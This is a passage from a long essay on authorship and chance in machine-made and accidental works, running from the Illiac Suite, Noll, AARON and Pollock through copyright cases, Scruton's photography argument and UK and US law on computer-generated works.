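With 7 as the seed, the first step gives 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. The next gives 5 × 6 + 3 = 33, which leaves 1. The sequence begins 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and passes through every number from 0 to 15 once before returning to 7.

The rule and the seed fix the whole sequence, but what a person can foresee depends on what they know. Someone shown only 7, 6, 1, 8, 11 has little chance of guessing that 10 comes next, although they might notice that odd and even numbers alternate. Someone who knows the rule can work it out in seconds, and can find later numbers without taking every step. After a thousand steps the number is 15, because 992 of the steps are complete rounds of sixteen and the remaining eight lead from 7 to 15.

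Someone who knows the rule can also choose the result, unlike the thrower of a fair die. To get a four, they can start at 13, since 5 × 13 + 3 = 68, which leaves a remainder of 4.

This works because the rule is tiny. Practical programs use much larger numbers and may put them through thousands of further steps. The result is just as fixed, but the programmer can seldom work it out without running the program. The same is true of the seeds used by image models, and the programmer can seldom work back from a desired picture to a seed. Someone who didn't know the rule couldn't predict the results of even a short one. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. A machine may do only what its program determines, but this doesn't show that the programmer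 chose the details of the output.

### Rules and random notes in the Illiac Suite

Lovelace's suggestion about music became practical in the 1950s. At the University of Illinois, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson programmed the Illiac computer to produce the material for a string quartet. They explained in *Experimental Music* (1959) that the program generated random whole numbers, up to about a thousand a second, and treated them as notes. It tested each note against rules of composition that the two men had turned into arithmetic, kept it if it passed, and otherwise tried another.

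Hiller and Isaacson calculated their random numbers. In one worked example, they multiply 0.2718 by 7 to get 1.9026. The whole-number part, 1, is the first random number. Multiplying the remaining 0.9026 by 7 gives 6.3182, so the second is 6, and the next three are 2, 1 and 4. In earlier research on the method, they had found no sign of repetition after 840,000 trials.

Hiller and Isaacson's first melodies used the fifteen white notes from the C below middle C to the C above it, and followed four rules. A melody had to begin and end on middle C, stay within an octave, and avoid the awkward leaps of a tritone or a seventh. At first the program discarded the whole melody whenever a note broke a rule, so long melodies rarely survived. Hiller and Isaacson then made it replace only the offending note, and erase the composition and start again if fifty attempts failed. They compared this to the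 way a composer tries notes until one fits and erases finished work only when nothing does.

Listeners can hear the effect of the rules in the second movement of the *Illiac Suite*. It begins with completely random white notes, and each pair of phrases adds more rules of counterpoint, the art of combining melodies. The third movement adds rhythm, loudness and playing instructions such as plucking the strings. In the fourth, tables of probabilities set the chance of each note, and many of those probabilities depend on the notes that came before.

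Hiller and Isaacson skipped much of the usual work of selection, such as adopting particular phrases because they liked them. In the foreword to the score, *Illiac Suite for String Quartet* (1957), they explained that they had sampled the computer's output without bias instead of choosing the best passages, because they regarded the piece as "a research record". They did decide the form and speed of the movements, and they moved the cello part down an octave and the violins up one.

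Hiller and Isaacson had a much stronger claim to the rules, though this also varied between movements. The counterpoint rules came from a 1725 textbook by J. J. Fux, who had codified the style of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina. Hiller and Isaacson chose those rules and decided how to program them, but many features of the result came from older music, much as the shape of the Meshwerks models came from Toyota. The probability tables in the fourth movement were more the two men's own work. Nobody picked the individual notes, which depended on both the rules and the random numbers.

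The two men wrote that a computer's operator must foresee the total course of a calculation even when the specific results are unpredictable. The random numbers perhaps gave the machine "a very primitive sort of unpredictability", but they thought this could hardly count as creativity. A computer could not yet look for new musical principles, and people had to supply them in detail. Their position was close to the one Lovelace had taken a century earlier, although they had a working machine.

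### Noll and the Copyright Office

When A. Michael Noll, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, tried to register a computer picture for copyright, he found it mattered that the random numbers were calculated. ZKM, a museum of art and media in Karlsruhe, includes his account on its page for the picture, *Gaussian-Quadratic*.

Noll began programming pictures in 1962 and made *Gaussian-Quadratic* in 1963. According to the Computer History Museum, the program drew lines connecting 100 points. Their horizontal positions were random numbers clustered around a middle value, and their vertical positions came from a quadratic equation. The plotter could not handle a height above 1,023, so greater heights started again from the bottom, and 1,030, for example, became 6. Noll had not planned this, but he liked the jagged result, which reminded him of a Cubist painting by Picasso.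 The program could produce many versions of a pattern, and he kept the ones he preferred. When a negative later slipped in an enlarger and doubled the image, he liked that too and had a print made.

After a New York gallery exhibited the picture in April 1965, a Bell Labs lawyer suggested registering it. Noll told the Copyright Office that it was computer art, and the Office replied that it could register only works by humans. He explained that a program combining mathematics with randomness had created the picture. The Office answered that it could not register randomness. Noll then pointed out that a program had also calculated the "randomness", which only appeared random to humans. The Office accepted this and registered the picture. That same year, the head of the Office publicly asked whether works made with computers had human authors.

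The details of the exchange come from Noll's memory, in an account he wrote in November 2025, sixty years after the event. The catalogue of the V&A museum in London quotes another account by him, in which the Office first refused the picture because "a machine had generated the work" and later accepted it.

If the exchange went as he remembers, Noll was right about the numbers, but his answer had little to do with authorship. A calculated position is fixed in advance, but he could foresee it no better than the throw of a die, and he didn't choose it. If he had thrown dice and typed in the results, he would have contributed just as much to the picture. The choices he did make would have been a better argument. He chose the equation, the spread of the points and the lines between them, and he selected this version from many others. He also adopted the fold at the top of the plotter's range,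 and unlike the police officer who searches security footage, he wrote the program that made the image.

### Harold Cohen and AARON

The painter Harold Cohen represented Britain at the Venice Biennale in 1966. He learned to program after moving to California and spent more than forty years on a single drawing program, AARON. In his 1979 paper *What Is an Image?*, he asked what it takes for people to see a set of marks as an image, and he used AARON to try out answers.

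Cohen wrote rules for the program on subjects such as closed and open shapes, inside and outside, and the use of empty space, but gave it no pictures to copy or alter. AARON had no camera, but it kept a record of the drawing so far and used this to work out what to add. To draw a line, it steered towards a destination and corrected its course along the way, which made the line look freehand. Random numbers settled many details within limits Cohen set. A plotter or a small wheeled robot then drew the lines on paper. In the 1980s Cohen added rules about how bodies and plants are put together, and AARON began to produce figures among foliage. For years he coloured many of the drawings himself. In 1995, at the Computer Museum in Boston, he showed a version that worked out the colours and applied them with a painting machine.

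Cohen's remarks about the drawings were sometimes hard to reconcile. In a 1995 essay, *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter*, he asked what AARON was making if not art, and how its output differed from real art apart from its origin. Yet he refused to call the program creative until it did things that could not have resulted from what he had put into it. That requirement is stricter than Turing's, because a drawing can surprise its programmer and still follow entirely from the program. In a 2010 lecture, *Driving the Creative Machine*, he attributed the creativity to his dialogue with the program.

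Cohen also liked to joke that he would be the first artist to have a posthumous exhibition of new work. In the joke, drawings made after his death count as his, although he could not have seen, selected or corrected any of them. Under the intervention criterion he would have no share in those drawings, and under the foreseeability criterion he would have a share only in their general character. His claim would rest on the rules he wrote, so it would be strong for how a figure stands or a line wavers, and weak for whatever he left to random numbers.

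## Accident, chance and automatic pictures, 1945 to the 2020s

Harold Cohen deliberately left details of his drawings to random numbers. Unplanned features more often come from accidents, such as a slipped hand or a misjudged line. In 1945 and 1951, an American judge considered whether a person can own such a feature.

### Slips in copying

The 1945 case, *Chamberlin v. Uris Sales Corporation*, concerned a board game. According to the trial judge, Bright (1944), Raymond Sabin obtained the copyright in the "Acy-Ducy Game and Rules" in 1928, and it later passed to Emma Chamberlin and then to her son, who sued the Uris company for infringement. The registered rules included a drawing of the board, which copied a traditional backgammon board but had some accidental defects in its shading.

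On appeal, Frank (1945), in *Chamberlin v. Uris Sales Corporation*, held that these defects did not make the drawing original, because they added nothing to its worth and an ordinary observer wouldn't notice them. The Uris company had written its own version of the rules, so the son lost. Frank also considered a copyist who makes an error, sees that it makes the copy more distinctive and wants to keep it. This person "might perhaps obtain a valid copyright", but a court would first have to decide whether a lack of intention rules out originality, which Frank left undecided. In a footnote he remarked that it isn't easy to tell what is intended in a work of genius, since a painter's admired distortions may be due to defective muscles.

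Six years later he answered the question in a case brought by the print dealer Alfred Bell. An earlier decision in the case, *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc* (Smith, 1947), records that Bell had ordered eight mezzotints of old master paintings from three engravers. To make a mezzotint, an engraver roughens a metal plate so that it prints solid black, then scrapes parts of it smooth to produce lighter tones. The defendants made and sold colour lithographs of the mezzotints. They argued that the engravers had merely reproduced paintings that anyone was free to copy, and that the Constitution required authors to be as inventive as patent holders.

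Frank (1951), in *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.*, rejected both arguments. He wrote that a work is original if it owes its origin to its author, and that it need not be new. Two people who independently map the same place can each have a copyright, even if their maps are identical. Someone who reworks an old picture needs to contribute only a variation that is more than trivial and recognizably "his own".

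There was evidence that the engravers had not meant to imitate the paintings exactly. Frank added that their copyrights would be valid even if the differences were accidental. Bad eyesight, defective muscles or the shock of a clap of thunder might make a copy different enough for copyright, and an author who hit upon such a variation "may adopt it as his and copyright it". His footnotes cite Plutarch's painter with the sponge and a claim that the beauty of the singing voice depends on a dysfunction of the vocal cords.

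Frank didn't need the remark about thunder to decide the case, because the evidence pointed to deliberate differences. Lawyers call such a remark dictum, and later courts may follow it but don't have to.

### What a person can adopt

The two sides in a lawsuit over a picture that Jason Allen made partly with the image model Midjourney read Frank's remark differently. Allen argued for a broad reading, under which an artist can adopt even results entirely outside the artist's control. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government argued for a narrower reading, under which a person's own expression is original to that person whether deliberate or inadvertent, but nobody becomes the author of someone else's expression by adopting it.

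Frank's examples favour the narrow reading because nobody in them came across a finished picture and decided to keep it. The copyist has weak eyes or muscles, or a hand that jumps at thunder, and the painter threw the sponge.

The narrow reading doesn't easily explain why Frank mentioned adoption. If a slip is already the engraver's because it came from the engraver's hand, the engraver doesn't need to adopt it. Adoption may matter instead because an engraver who dislikes a slip can often rework that part of the plate, so leaving it alone is a choice about that particular feature. The engraver didn't control the line when the thunder struck, but meets the intervention criterion afterwards. An engraver who never notices the slip might still own the print, since nobody else made it, but wouldn't have chosen the line.

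The thunder might instead shake a bottle of acid off a shelf, and the acid might eat a pattern into the plate. The engraver could then adopt the pattern under the broad reading, but under the narrow one could own only what they went on to do with the plate. Ginsburg and Budiardjo's requirement that an author take part in the execution supports the narrow reading.

### Pollock's paint and Cage's coins

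From 1947 Jackson Pollock laid canvases on the floor and poured or flicked paint onto them, often from sticks and hardened brushes. He told the interviewer William Wright in 1950 that experience had made it possible to control the flow of the paint to a great extent, and said, "I deny the accident." He had no exact image of a canvas before he began, but he had a general notion of the result.

Pollock's claim that he could control the paint "to a great extent" is easier to believe than his flat denial of accident. He could deliberately make a line thinner by moving his arm faster, or let paint pool by slowing down, but he could hardly have chosen the shape of every splash. In a statement published in the winter of 1947–48, he wrote that he wasn't aware of what he was doing while he was "in" a painting and saw what he had been about only later, but that he had no fear of making changes. He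 therefore had considerable control over the lines and many chances to intervene, but could only partly foresee the whole painting. The U.S. Copyright Office later used him as an example of an author who keeps control of an unpredictable process.

The composer John Cage used chance to avoid making this kind of decision. For his piano piece *Music of Changes* (1951), he drew up charts with 64 cells each, including charts for sounds, durations and loudness. Half the cells in the sound charts were silences. He tossed three coins six times to get one of the 64 figures in the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination, and the figure's number determined which cell he used. After many tosses he had a complete score, which the pianist has to follow. Cage said in 1952 that the method made it possible to compose music whose continuity was "free of individual taste and memory".

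Hiller and Isaacson's computer program discarded random notes that broke the rules of counterpoint. Cage did not filter the results of his coin tosses this way, so he controlled the music almost entirely through the charts. He decided which sounds could occur and how likely silence was, but not which sound would follow another.

Cage's acceptance of the sequence does not fit neatly with Frank's idea of adoption, because Frank had in mind an author who sees a variation and keeps it, whereas Cage agreed to accept the sequence before he knew what it was. The sequence is also hard to call Cage's own unplanned expression. An engraver's weak eyesight affects every line in a way peculiar to that engraver, but the coins would have behaved in much the same way for anyone. Cage has a better claim to authorship as someone who planned a process and carried it out, like Ginsburg and Budiardjo's photographer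 who leaves a camera on a timer. That claim can cover the score as a whole, even though the coins determined the order of the sounds.

### A garden in Chicago

Plants go on changing after an artist has arranged them, which makes it harder to say what the artist made. In 1984 Chapman Kelley, a painter known for pictures of flowers within ellipses, installed *Wildflower Works* in Chicago's Grant Park, a garden of two elliptical beds covering an acre and a half. Kelley chose 48 to 60 native species and arranged them to bloom in sequence, with brighter colours towards the centre of each bed. Volunteers planted at least 200,000 seedlings under his direction.

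Kelley and the volunteers weeded, pruned and replanted for years. Some species spread, others died, and birds and the wind brought seeds that nobody had chosen. In 2004 the Chicago Park District reduced the garden to less than half its size and turned the ellipses into rectangles. Kelley sued for $25 million under the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, which lets the makers of certain artworks prevent changes that would harm their honour or reputation.

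The Act protects only works that qualify for copyright. The trial judge ruled that the garden wasn't original enough, partly because Kelley was not the first to arrange wildflowers in ellipses. Writing for the appeal court in *Chapman Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, Sykes (2011) said this confused originality with novelty. Nobody claimed that Kelley had copied the garden, and it plainly had some creative spark.

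Kelley still lost. The court held that a living garden is not authored in the sense copyright requires, because most of its form and appearance comes from natural forces. It also held that a garden does not meet copyright's requirement that a work be fixed, or stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a brief period. A garden changes too much for anyone to tell later whether it has been copied. Sykes noted that a designer can claim copyright in a written plan for a garden.

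The court left open the possibility that some art containing living things can have copyright. It offered no opinion on Jeff Koons's *Puppy*, a 43-foot metal frame in the shape of a dog, covered with flowers. It also did not decide whether Kelley's garden met the Act's requirement of being a painting or a sculpture, because the Park District had not contested that point on appeal, an omission Sykes called "astonishing".

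*Shape Shifters*, an article on copyright in living art, disputes the second reason and argues that the court distorted the statutory definition of fixation. The first reason is also questionable. The court accepted that a person determines a garden's initial arrangement but said this was not the right kind of authorship. Yet Sarony won his case in 1884 largely because he had arranged things he hadn't made, including draperies and light. If each feature is considered separately, the ellipses and the planned order of blooming were Kelley's, and his share shrank as the plants spread. That would be a reason to give him limited protection, though a court would still need to know which state of the garden it was protecting.

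### A monkey's photographs

In 2011 the wildlife photographer David Slater left his camera unattended in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, and a crested macaque called Naruto allegedly used it to photograph himself. Slater published the pictures in a book that named him and his company as the copyright owners, though it described the monkey pressing the shutter button. The animal rights organisation PETA sued Slater in 2015 on Naruto's behalf, claiming that the monkey was the author and owner.

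In *Naruto v. Slater*, a federal appeals court held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act because the Act doesn't expressly authorise them to (Bea, 2018). An earlier decision about whales and dolphins had required such authorisation before an animal could sue under a statute. Bea also pointed out that the Act gives rights to an author's widow, widower and children, words that imply a human author. The decision is narrower than a ruling that nobody owns a photograph taken by an animal, which is how people often cite it.

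The same precedent obliged the court to accept that Naruto's claim met the Constitution's separate requirements for bringing a lawsuit. One of the three judges disagreed and thought the court had no power to consider the copyright question. The court ruled even though Slater had already settled. Under the settlement, Slater promised a quarter of the picture's later gross earnings to groups that protect Indonesian monkeys, according to the ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case*.

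The court never considered whether Slater was the author, and the answer depends on facts it didn't need to establish. If he put the camera down and walked off, he determined very little about the pictures. If he chose the place, the lens and the direction of the camera, and left the monkeys only to press the button, he was closer to the photographer with a timer. Buying the camera would not make him the author, just as paying for the cricketers' photograph did not make the London studio owners its authors.

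### Scruton's ideal photograph

The monkey pressed a button and the camera did the rest, and many people take photographs the same way. Scruton (1981), in *Photography and Representation*, argued that this automatic process prevents photography from being a representational art. He was asking about artistic expression rather than ownership, but the answer depends on how much of a picture a photographer can be responsible for.

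Scruton compared an ideal painting with an ideal photograph. "Ideal" does not mean excellent here. An ideal photograph is a logical fiction that contains only what distinguishes photography from painting. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An ideal photograph stands in a causal relation to its subject, whereas an ideal painting stands in an intentional one.
2. The causal process records how the subject looked at a particular moment, and the photographer's intention is no essential part of it.
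3. A picture is representational art only if it expresses a thought about its subject, which viewers can grasp from the way the picture presents it.
4. An ideal photograph therefore cannot express a thought about its subject, and viewers can be interested in it only as a substitute for seeing the subject.
5. So photography is not a representational art.

The first premise rests on a difference between what paintings and photographs imply. A painting of a man need not be of any particular man, and if it is, he need not have looked that way. Its subject depends on what the painter intended. If an ideal photograph shows a man, that man existed and looked roughly as he does in the picture.

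Scruton illustrates the third premise with the barmaid's hands on the counter in Manet's *Bar aux Folies-Bergère*. A viewer may find them interesting because the way Manet painted them reveals her character. Meeting the barmaid would not satisfy this interest, because it is an interest in the painting.

A photograph can also reveal character, but Scruton distinguishes a sign from an expression. If a man stays silent when asked to defend a friend, a listener may infer that the friend is guilty, but the man has not expressed that thought. Similarly, a photograph can show a look that is a sign of cruelty without expressing anything about cruelty.

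Scruton considers a staged photograph of a draped nude, titled *Venus*. In his view, the photographer used the model to represent Venus but did so before taking the picture, so the result is a photograph of a representation. Everything the U.S. Supreme Court credited to Sarony also came before the exposure, so Scruton could accept all of it and still deny that the photographic process itself expressed any of it.

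Scruton also answers the philosopher Richard Wollheim's example of someone who photographs a drunken tramp and labels the picture *Silenus*, after the drunken companion of the Greek god Dionysus. Scruton argues that the camera here only points to the tramp, which a finger could do just as well.

*Action and Standing a Round* explains the argument with an example. Someone intentionally turns on a light downstairs and, without knowing that burglars are there, unintentionally frightens them away. The essay suggests that, for Scruton, taking a photograph is like turning on the light, and the picture's particular qualities are like the burglars' flight. It adds that some postmodern artists and critics like photography precisely because it weakens the author's intention. Cage had valued his coins for a similar reason.

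The comparison fits a camera set off by mistake much better than a planned photograph. A photographer who opens the aperture wide to blur the background intends the blur as well as the click. Scruton accepts that actual photographers do more than the ideal requires, but describes this as an attempt to "pollute the ideal of their craft" with the aims and methods of painting. His conclusion is about photography in general, but his argument establishes it only for an imaginary kind of photograph from which he has removed most of the photographer's choices.

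### Replies to Scruton

In *Photography and Causation*, Dawn Wilson (publishing as Phillips, 2009) concedes that Scruton's argument is robust if one accepts his definition of the ideal photograph and his account of art. She accepts that the photographic process is purely causal but denies that this gives the photograph a subject. She points out that the tide causes a line of debris on a beach, yet nobody calls the line a picture of the tide. A toy horse in front of the camera helps to cause the photograph, much as a brush and yellow ochre help to cause a painting. The horse may be the photograph's subject, but the causal relation alone doesn't make it so.

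In Phillips's account, light first forms an image inside the camera, which changes whenever the scene does, like a reflection in a mirror. A light-sensitive surface then records the light over a period of time. She calls this recording the photographic event. There is a photograph only after further processing. She argues that Scruton's ideal photograph is just the changing image, before anything has recorded it.

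Her example of a moving train shows why the recording matters. During a long exposure, the train leaves a streak across the picture. Nobody beside the track would have seen that streak, and it doesn't appear in the image of light inside the camera. This is good evidence against the claim that a photograph must show how its subject looked. The photographer can also control the streak, because a shorter exposure would have produced a sharper image of the train.

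Phillips refutes Scruton's step from cause to subject, but she says she has not refuted the doubt behind his argument. A photograph without a subject may be even less suited to expressing thoughts about one. By her definition, a wooden panel bleached by sunlight around a piece of fabric is also a photograph, even if nobody intended anything by it. Her account allows for the photographer's intention, but it takes a separate argument to show how viewers can recognise a thought in the photograph.

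Dominic McIver Lopes first attacked a different premise. In *The Aesthetics of Photographic Transparency* (2003), he accepted that people see things through photographs but argued that this differs from seeing them face to face. A photograph can hold a movement still and separate an object from its surroundings, so a viewer can be interested in seeing the object through the photograph. This defeats the claim that a photograph interests people only as a substitute for its subject, but not the claim that photographs express no thoughts, since a security camera can also freeze a movement.

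In *Four Arts of Photography* (2016), Lopes went further and built on the idea of a photographic event. On this account, a photograph is an image made by a marking process that uses information recorded from light, and people can make or direct the marks. Diarmuid Costello defends a similar view in *On Photography* (2018). Both reject the premise that a photograph's causal origin leaves no essential place for the photographer's intention. They count shading part of a print in the darkroom to make a face lighter as photography, not as borrowing from painting.

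This is a better answer to Scruton, because it explains how a photographer can shape the way viewers see a subject. The lightened face differs from the face in front of the camera, and the difference can express something about the sitter. But the more a picture depends on such work, the less reason viewers have to trust it as a record. *The Real Challenge to Photography (as Communicative Representational Art)* sets aside Scruton's argument as unclear and defends the more limited claim that what it calls "authentic" photography cannot develop fully as a communicative representational art. Some photographs could still express a great deal even if that claim is true.

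In *Does a Mechanistic Etiology Reduce Artistic Agency?* (2017), Claire Anscomb asked whether an artist has less agency when a mechanical process produces the picture. In *Creative Agency as Executive Agency* (2021), she argued that the sceptics' case depends on assuming that controlling a picture's features means producing them by bodily movements alone. She rejected that standard as unrealistic. In her view, artists can also exercise creative agency by directing processes that don't depend on their beliefs about the subject.

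Anscomb is right about bodily movements, since a photographer can decide how long a shutter stays open without holding it open by hand. This removes a reason to think, as Scruton does, that an automatic step must break the link between intention and result, but it doesn't settle how much direction is enough to preserve that link.

That question becomes harder when the automatic process is an AI model. *How Do You Solve a Problem like DALL-E 2?* draws on Anscomb's work to argue that image models give their users creative agency, so the resulting images can be artworks. This is plausible for someone who has learned how a model responds and can use it to get a particular effect, but less so for someone who types "a wedding cake" and accepts the first picture.

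Anscomb also examines whether AI systems can be creative agents. In some experiments, people who didn't know that an AI system had made certain images rated them above images by human artists. She argues that looking creative in this way is not enough to credit the system as the images' creator. A low rating would not have shown that the system's user lacked agency either, since people can make poor pictures on their own.

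## Computer programs before courts and lawmakers, 1965 to 2018

By the mid-1960s, American copyright officials were receiving applications to register works made with the help of computers. They had to decide each application, so unlike philosophers, they could not leave open how much direction an automatic process needs before its result counts as someone's work.

### The Register's question

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Examining Division, Copyright Office* (1965) describes the first few applications to register computer-made works. In earlier years someone had applied to register a musical composition created by computer. In the year to June 1965, applicants claimed copyright in an abstract drawing, perhaps Noll's, and in various compilations. The examiners expected more such works and worried that applicants often wouldn't mention the computer. They couldn't refuse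 every work made with a computer, because writers keep the copyright in manuscripts they type on a typewriter, which is also a machine.

The examiners therefore asked whether a person had created the work using the computer as an instrument, or whether a machine had conceived and executed it. The *Final Report* of CONTU, an American commission on copyright and new technology, quotes a fuller version of the question from Abraham Kaminstein, who headed the Office as Register of Copyrights. He asked whether the computer was merely "an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had actually conceived and executed the "traditional element of authorship", by which he meant literary, artistic or musical expression, or elements such as selection and arrangement. His version is easier to apply because an examiner can consider the elements separately. For example, a person might select the entries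 in a directory and leave the machine to arrange them.

Both versions of the question allow only two answers, and many works fit neither. For example, Hiller and Isaacson conceived the rules of the *Illiac Suite*, but nobody conceived its individual notes. Officials did at least have to look at what each participant had done to answer the question, and the Office returned to it decades later when people tried to register AI images.

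The question also left out the program's owner, who might claim whatever other people made with it. The Office had begun registering programs as works in their own right about a year earlier, and it registered sixteen claims in the year to June 1965. One program arrived on magnetic tape, which the examiners couldn't read. A complete print-out would have been about twelve feet high, so they accepted printed samples from the beginning, middle and end.

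### CONTU and the inert instrument

Congress created the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) while revising the copyright statute, because the pending bill did not deal with the problems that photocopying and computers raised. In their 1978 report, the commissioners saw no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes any authorship. They considered it "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, that worked only when a person activated it and did only what that person directed. They cited a letter from John McCarthy, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford University, for the view that the possibility of machines creating works independently was too speculative to consider yet.

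Their description is close to Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine but adds the word "only", which Turing had pointed out she never used. It also fails to distinguish the direction given by a typist, who chooses each letter, from that given by someone who runs a composing program and may have no idea which note comes next.

The commissioners didn't demand much of the human author. They quoted Judge Frank's opinion on the mezzotints, which requires an author to add only something recognizably "his own", and concluded that copyright requires "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced". Taken literally, "at the time the work is produced" would rule out copyright in the posthumous exhibition of new work that Harold Cohen joked about, since all his effort would have come before his death. The commissioners probably weren't thinking of such a case. A photographer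 who leaves a camera on a timer also finishes the creative work before the picture is taken.

CONTU said the author of a program's output was the person who used the computer, and called this the "obvious answer". It considered writing the program entirely separate, just as writing a book is separate from translating it. A programmer could object if someone used the program without permission, but would not become the author of what it produced.

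This answer works poorly for the Eureka. A visitor who moved the lever employed the machine, but John Clark had chosen every word it could display. Either the visitor authored a line of Latin to which they contributed nothing, or the line fails the test of minimal creative effort and has no author. The comparison with translation doesn't help, because a translator chooses the words. The commissioners' answer works best for people such as Noll, who wrote the programs they used.

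One of the commissioners' footnotes describes a stricter practice. When someone applied to register music composed with a computer, the Copyright Office asked for details and registered it only if the applicant had exercised "sufficient control over the production of the work". A person can employ a computer without meeting this control criterion. The commissioners thought their own approach matched the Office's practice. They recommended no new legislation but advised Congress and the Office to keep watching how computers affected authorship.

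### Prize grids and a pen

A British copyright committee chaired by the judge John Whitford had reached a similar conclusion in 1977. It regarded the computer as a tool but looked for the author among the people who devised the instructions and supplied the data, so a programmer could qualify. Whitford decided such a case himself in 1985, *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post*.

The Express group had given out cards printed with five-letter codes for a prize competition. Each day its newspapers published a grid of twenty-five letters and two more rows of five, and readers checked their cards against them. The Liverpool company reprinted the letters in its own papers, so that people could play without buying an Express title. When the Express group asked for an injunction, the Liverpool company argued that the grids had no author because a computer had produced them.

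A Mr Ertel produced the grids. He began by writing out letters on paper, but found this laborious and wrote a program to do it. Whitford held that the computer was no more than Ertel's tool. He thought denying this was as unrealistic as suggesting that a pen, rather than the person writing with it, is the author of the text. He granted the injunction.

The comparison answers the Liverpool company's argument, since nobody was claiming royalties for the computer, but it overstates Ertel's control. Someone writing with a pen determines every letter, whereas Ertel determined the form of the grids and the method for filling them, and probably couldn't have known the letters in a particular grid before the program printed it. His claim meets the control criterion for the design of the grids but is weaker for the letters in any one of them. Whitford didn't have to consider the design and the letters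 separately. He also didn't have to choose between programmer and user, because Ertel was both.

### Section 9(3) and the person who makes the arrangements

Three years later Parliament dealt with works that might have no human author, which the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 calls computer-generated. Under section 9(3), the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating it. Copyright in such a work lasts fifty years.

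The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the reasons for the section. Lord Young of Graffham, the trade secretary, told the House of Lords that no earlier copyright legislation anywhere had tried to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. He wanted people to be able to invest in it with confidence. The section was also meant to cover weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules supplied by specialists. These were valuable, but it wasn't clear that copyright covered them.

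A court applying the Act first asks whether the work has a human author in the ordinary sense. If it does, section 9(3) does not apply. The Express grids would fall outside the section on Whitford's reasoning, because Ertel was their author. If the work has no such author, the court looks for whoever made the arrangements.

A person can make the arrangements for a work with very little say in what it is like. The Act defines the producer of a film in almost the same words, and a producer can make the necessary arrangements by hiring people and paying for equipment. The owners of the London photographic studio had done this for the picture of the Australian cricketers, but they lost in 1883 because they hadn't determined how the picture looked. An equivalent contribution might be enough under section 9(3). The section rewards organisation and investment, as the 1911 Act had done for the owners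 of photographic negatives, and none of the three criteria explains this.

Section 9(3) is also difficult to apply because it covers only original works. British courts now ask whether a work is its author's "own intellectual creation", expressing creative choices and a personal touch. It is hard to see whose personal touch a work could express if, by definition, it has no human author. The government thinks a court would be unlikely to conclude that the section can never apply, since Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect. But no court has explained what an original work without a human author would be like.

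### The proposal to repeal it

In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. It said it would prefer to remove the protection for computer-generated works unless people produced enough evidence of its benefits. Fewer than half of the 11,520 respondents answered the questions about this protection, and 78 percent of those who did so through the online survey opposed keeping it as it stood. Most responses came from the creative industries, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere. However, AI companies did little to defend the protection. OpenAI told the government that repeal wouldn't affect it, because it claims no copyright in what its models generate.

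The UK Government concluded in March 2026 that there was minimal evidence that anyone used the protection or that it encouraged creative work. Such works could be difficult and expensive to produce in the 1980s, but an AI model can now produce them cheaply in large numbers. A separate right in databases probably covers the weather data. The government also noted that the United States and China have no such provision and attract more investment in AI than Britain. Investment depends on much besides copyright, so the comparison shows only that a country can do without the provision.

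Repeal would leave other protection in place. Someone who used AI as an aid while making the creative choices would keep an ordinary copyright. Music and video made entirely by AI could still be protected as sound recordings and films, which British law doesn't require to be original. Repeal would mainly hurt people with text and pictures that no human author had shaped. About a third of respondents answered a question about how repeal would affect their own organisation, and 41 percent of those who did predicted a negative effect, often because they thought repeal would cause confusion.

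The government proposed to keep monitoring the section and to remove it if no evidence of its value appeared, but gave no date. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary published that month, described removal as likely but deferred. On 13 October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister to ask who was responsible for AI and copyright after a reorganisation of departments. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she wrote that the government "has yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take". None of her six questions to the minister concerned computer-generated works, and the repeal of section 9(3) was still only a proposal.

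### Are video game players authors?

With arcade games, courts had to consider a new kind of user, who changes what is on the screen many times a minute. Companies accused of copying games argued that if the players made the pictures, the manufacturers couldn't own them.

*Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982) concerned *Scramble*, a video game in which the player flies a spaceship over hostile ground, shooting at targets and bombing fuel depots. Konami had developed it in Japan, and Stern sold it in the United States. Omni Video Games sold an imitation under the same name. Omni argued that no two plays of the game were alike, so there was no fixed and original audiovisual work to own.

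The federal appeals court in New York held that the game's display qualified for copyright despite the player's participation, because a substantial part of it repeated from one game to the next. The spaceship, the ground and the targets looked the same each time, the scenes came in the same order, and the sounds didn't change.

Omni also argued that the display merely followed from the computer program, so any originality lay in the program. The court replied that somebody had imagined how the game would look and sound before anyone wrote the program to produce it. In this account, the designers controlled the display and foresaw what the mountains would look like, though not whether a given player would crash into them.

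*Midway v. Artic* (1983) concerned circuit boards that Artic sold. One sped up *Galaxian*, and another played a game almost identical to *Pac-Man*. The federal appeals court in Chicago asked whether playing was enough like writing or painting to make each game the player's work. It decided that playing was more like changing television channels, because the player could only choose among the limited number of image sequences that the game allowed. The court upheld an order against Artic.

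This is the control criterion, and the court applied it to the player as well as the manufacturer. The court's comparison with television is too dismissive of the player. Changing channels has no effect on the programmes, but a *Pac-Man* player who turns left at a corner deliberately changes where Pac-Man goes and how the ghosts pursue him. The limited number of sequences doesn't matter much either, since the number of pages that people can type on a typewriter is also finite.

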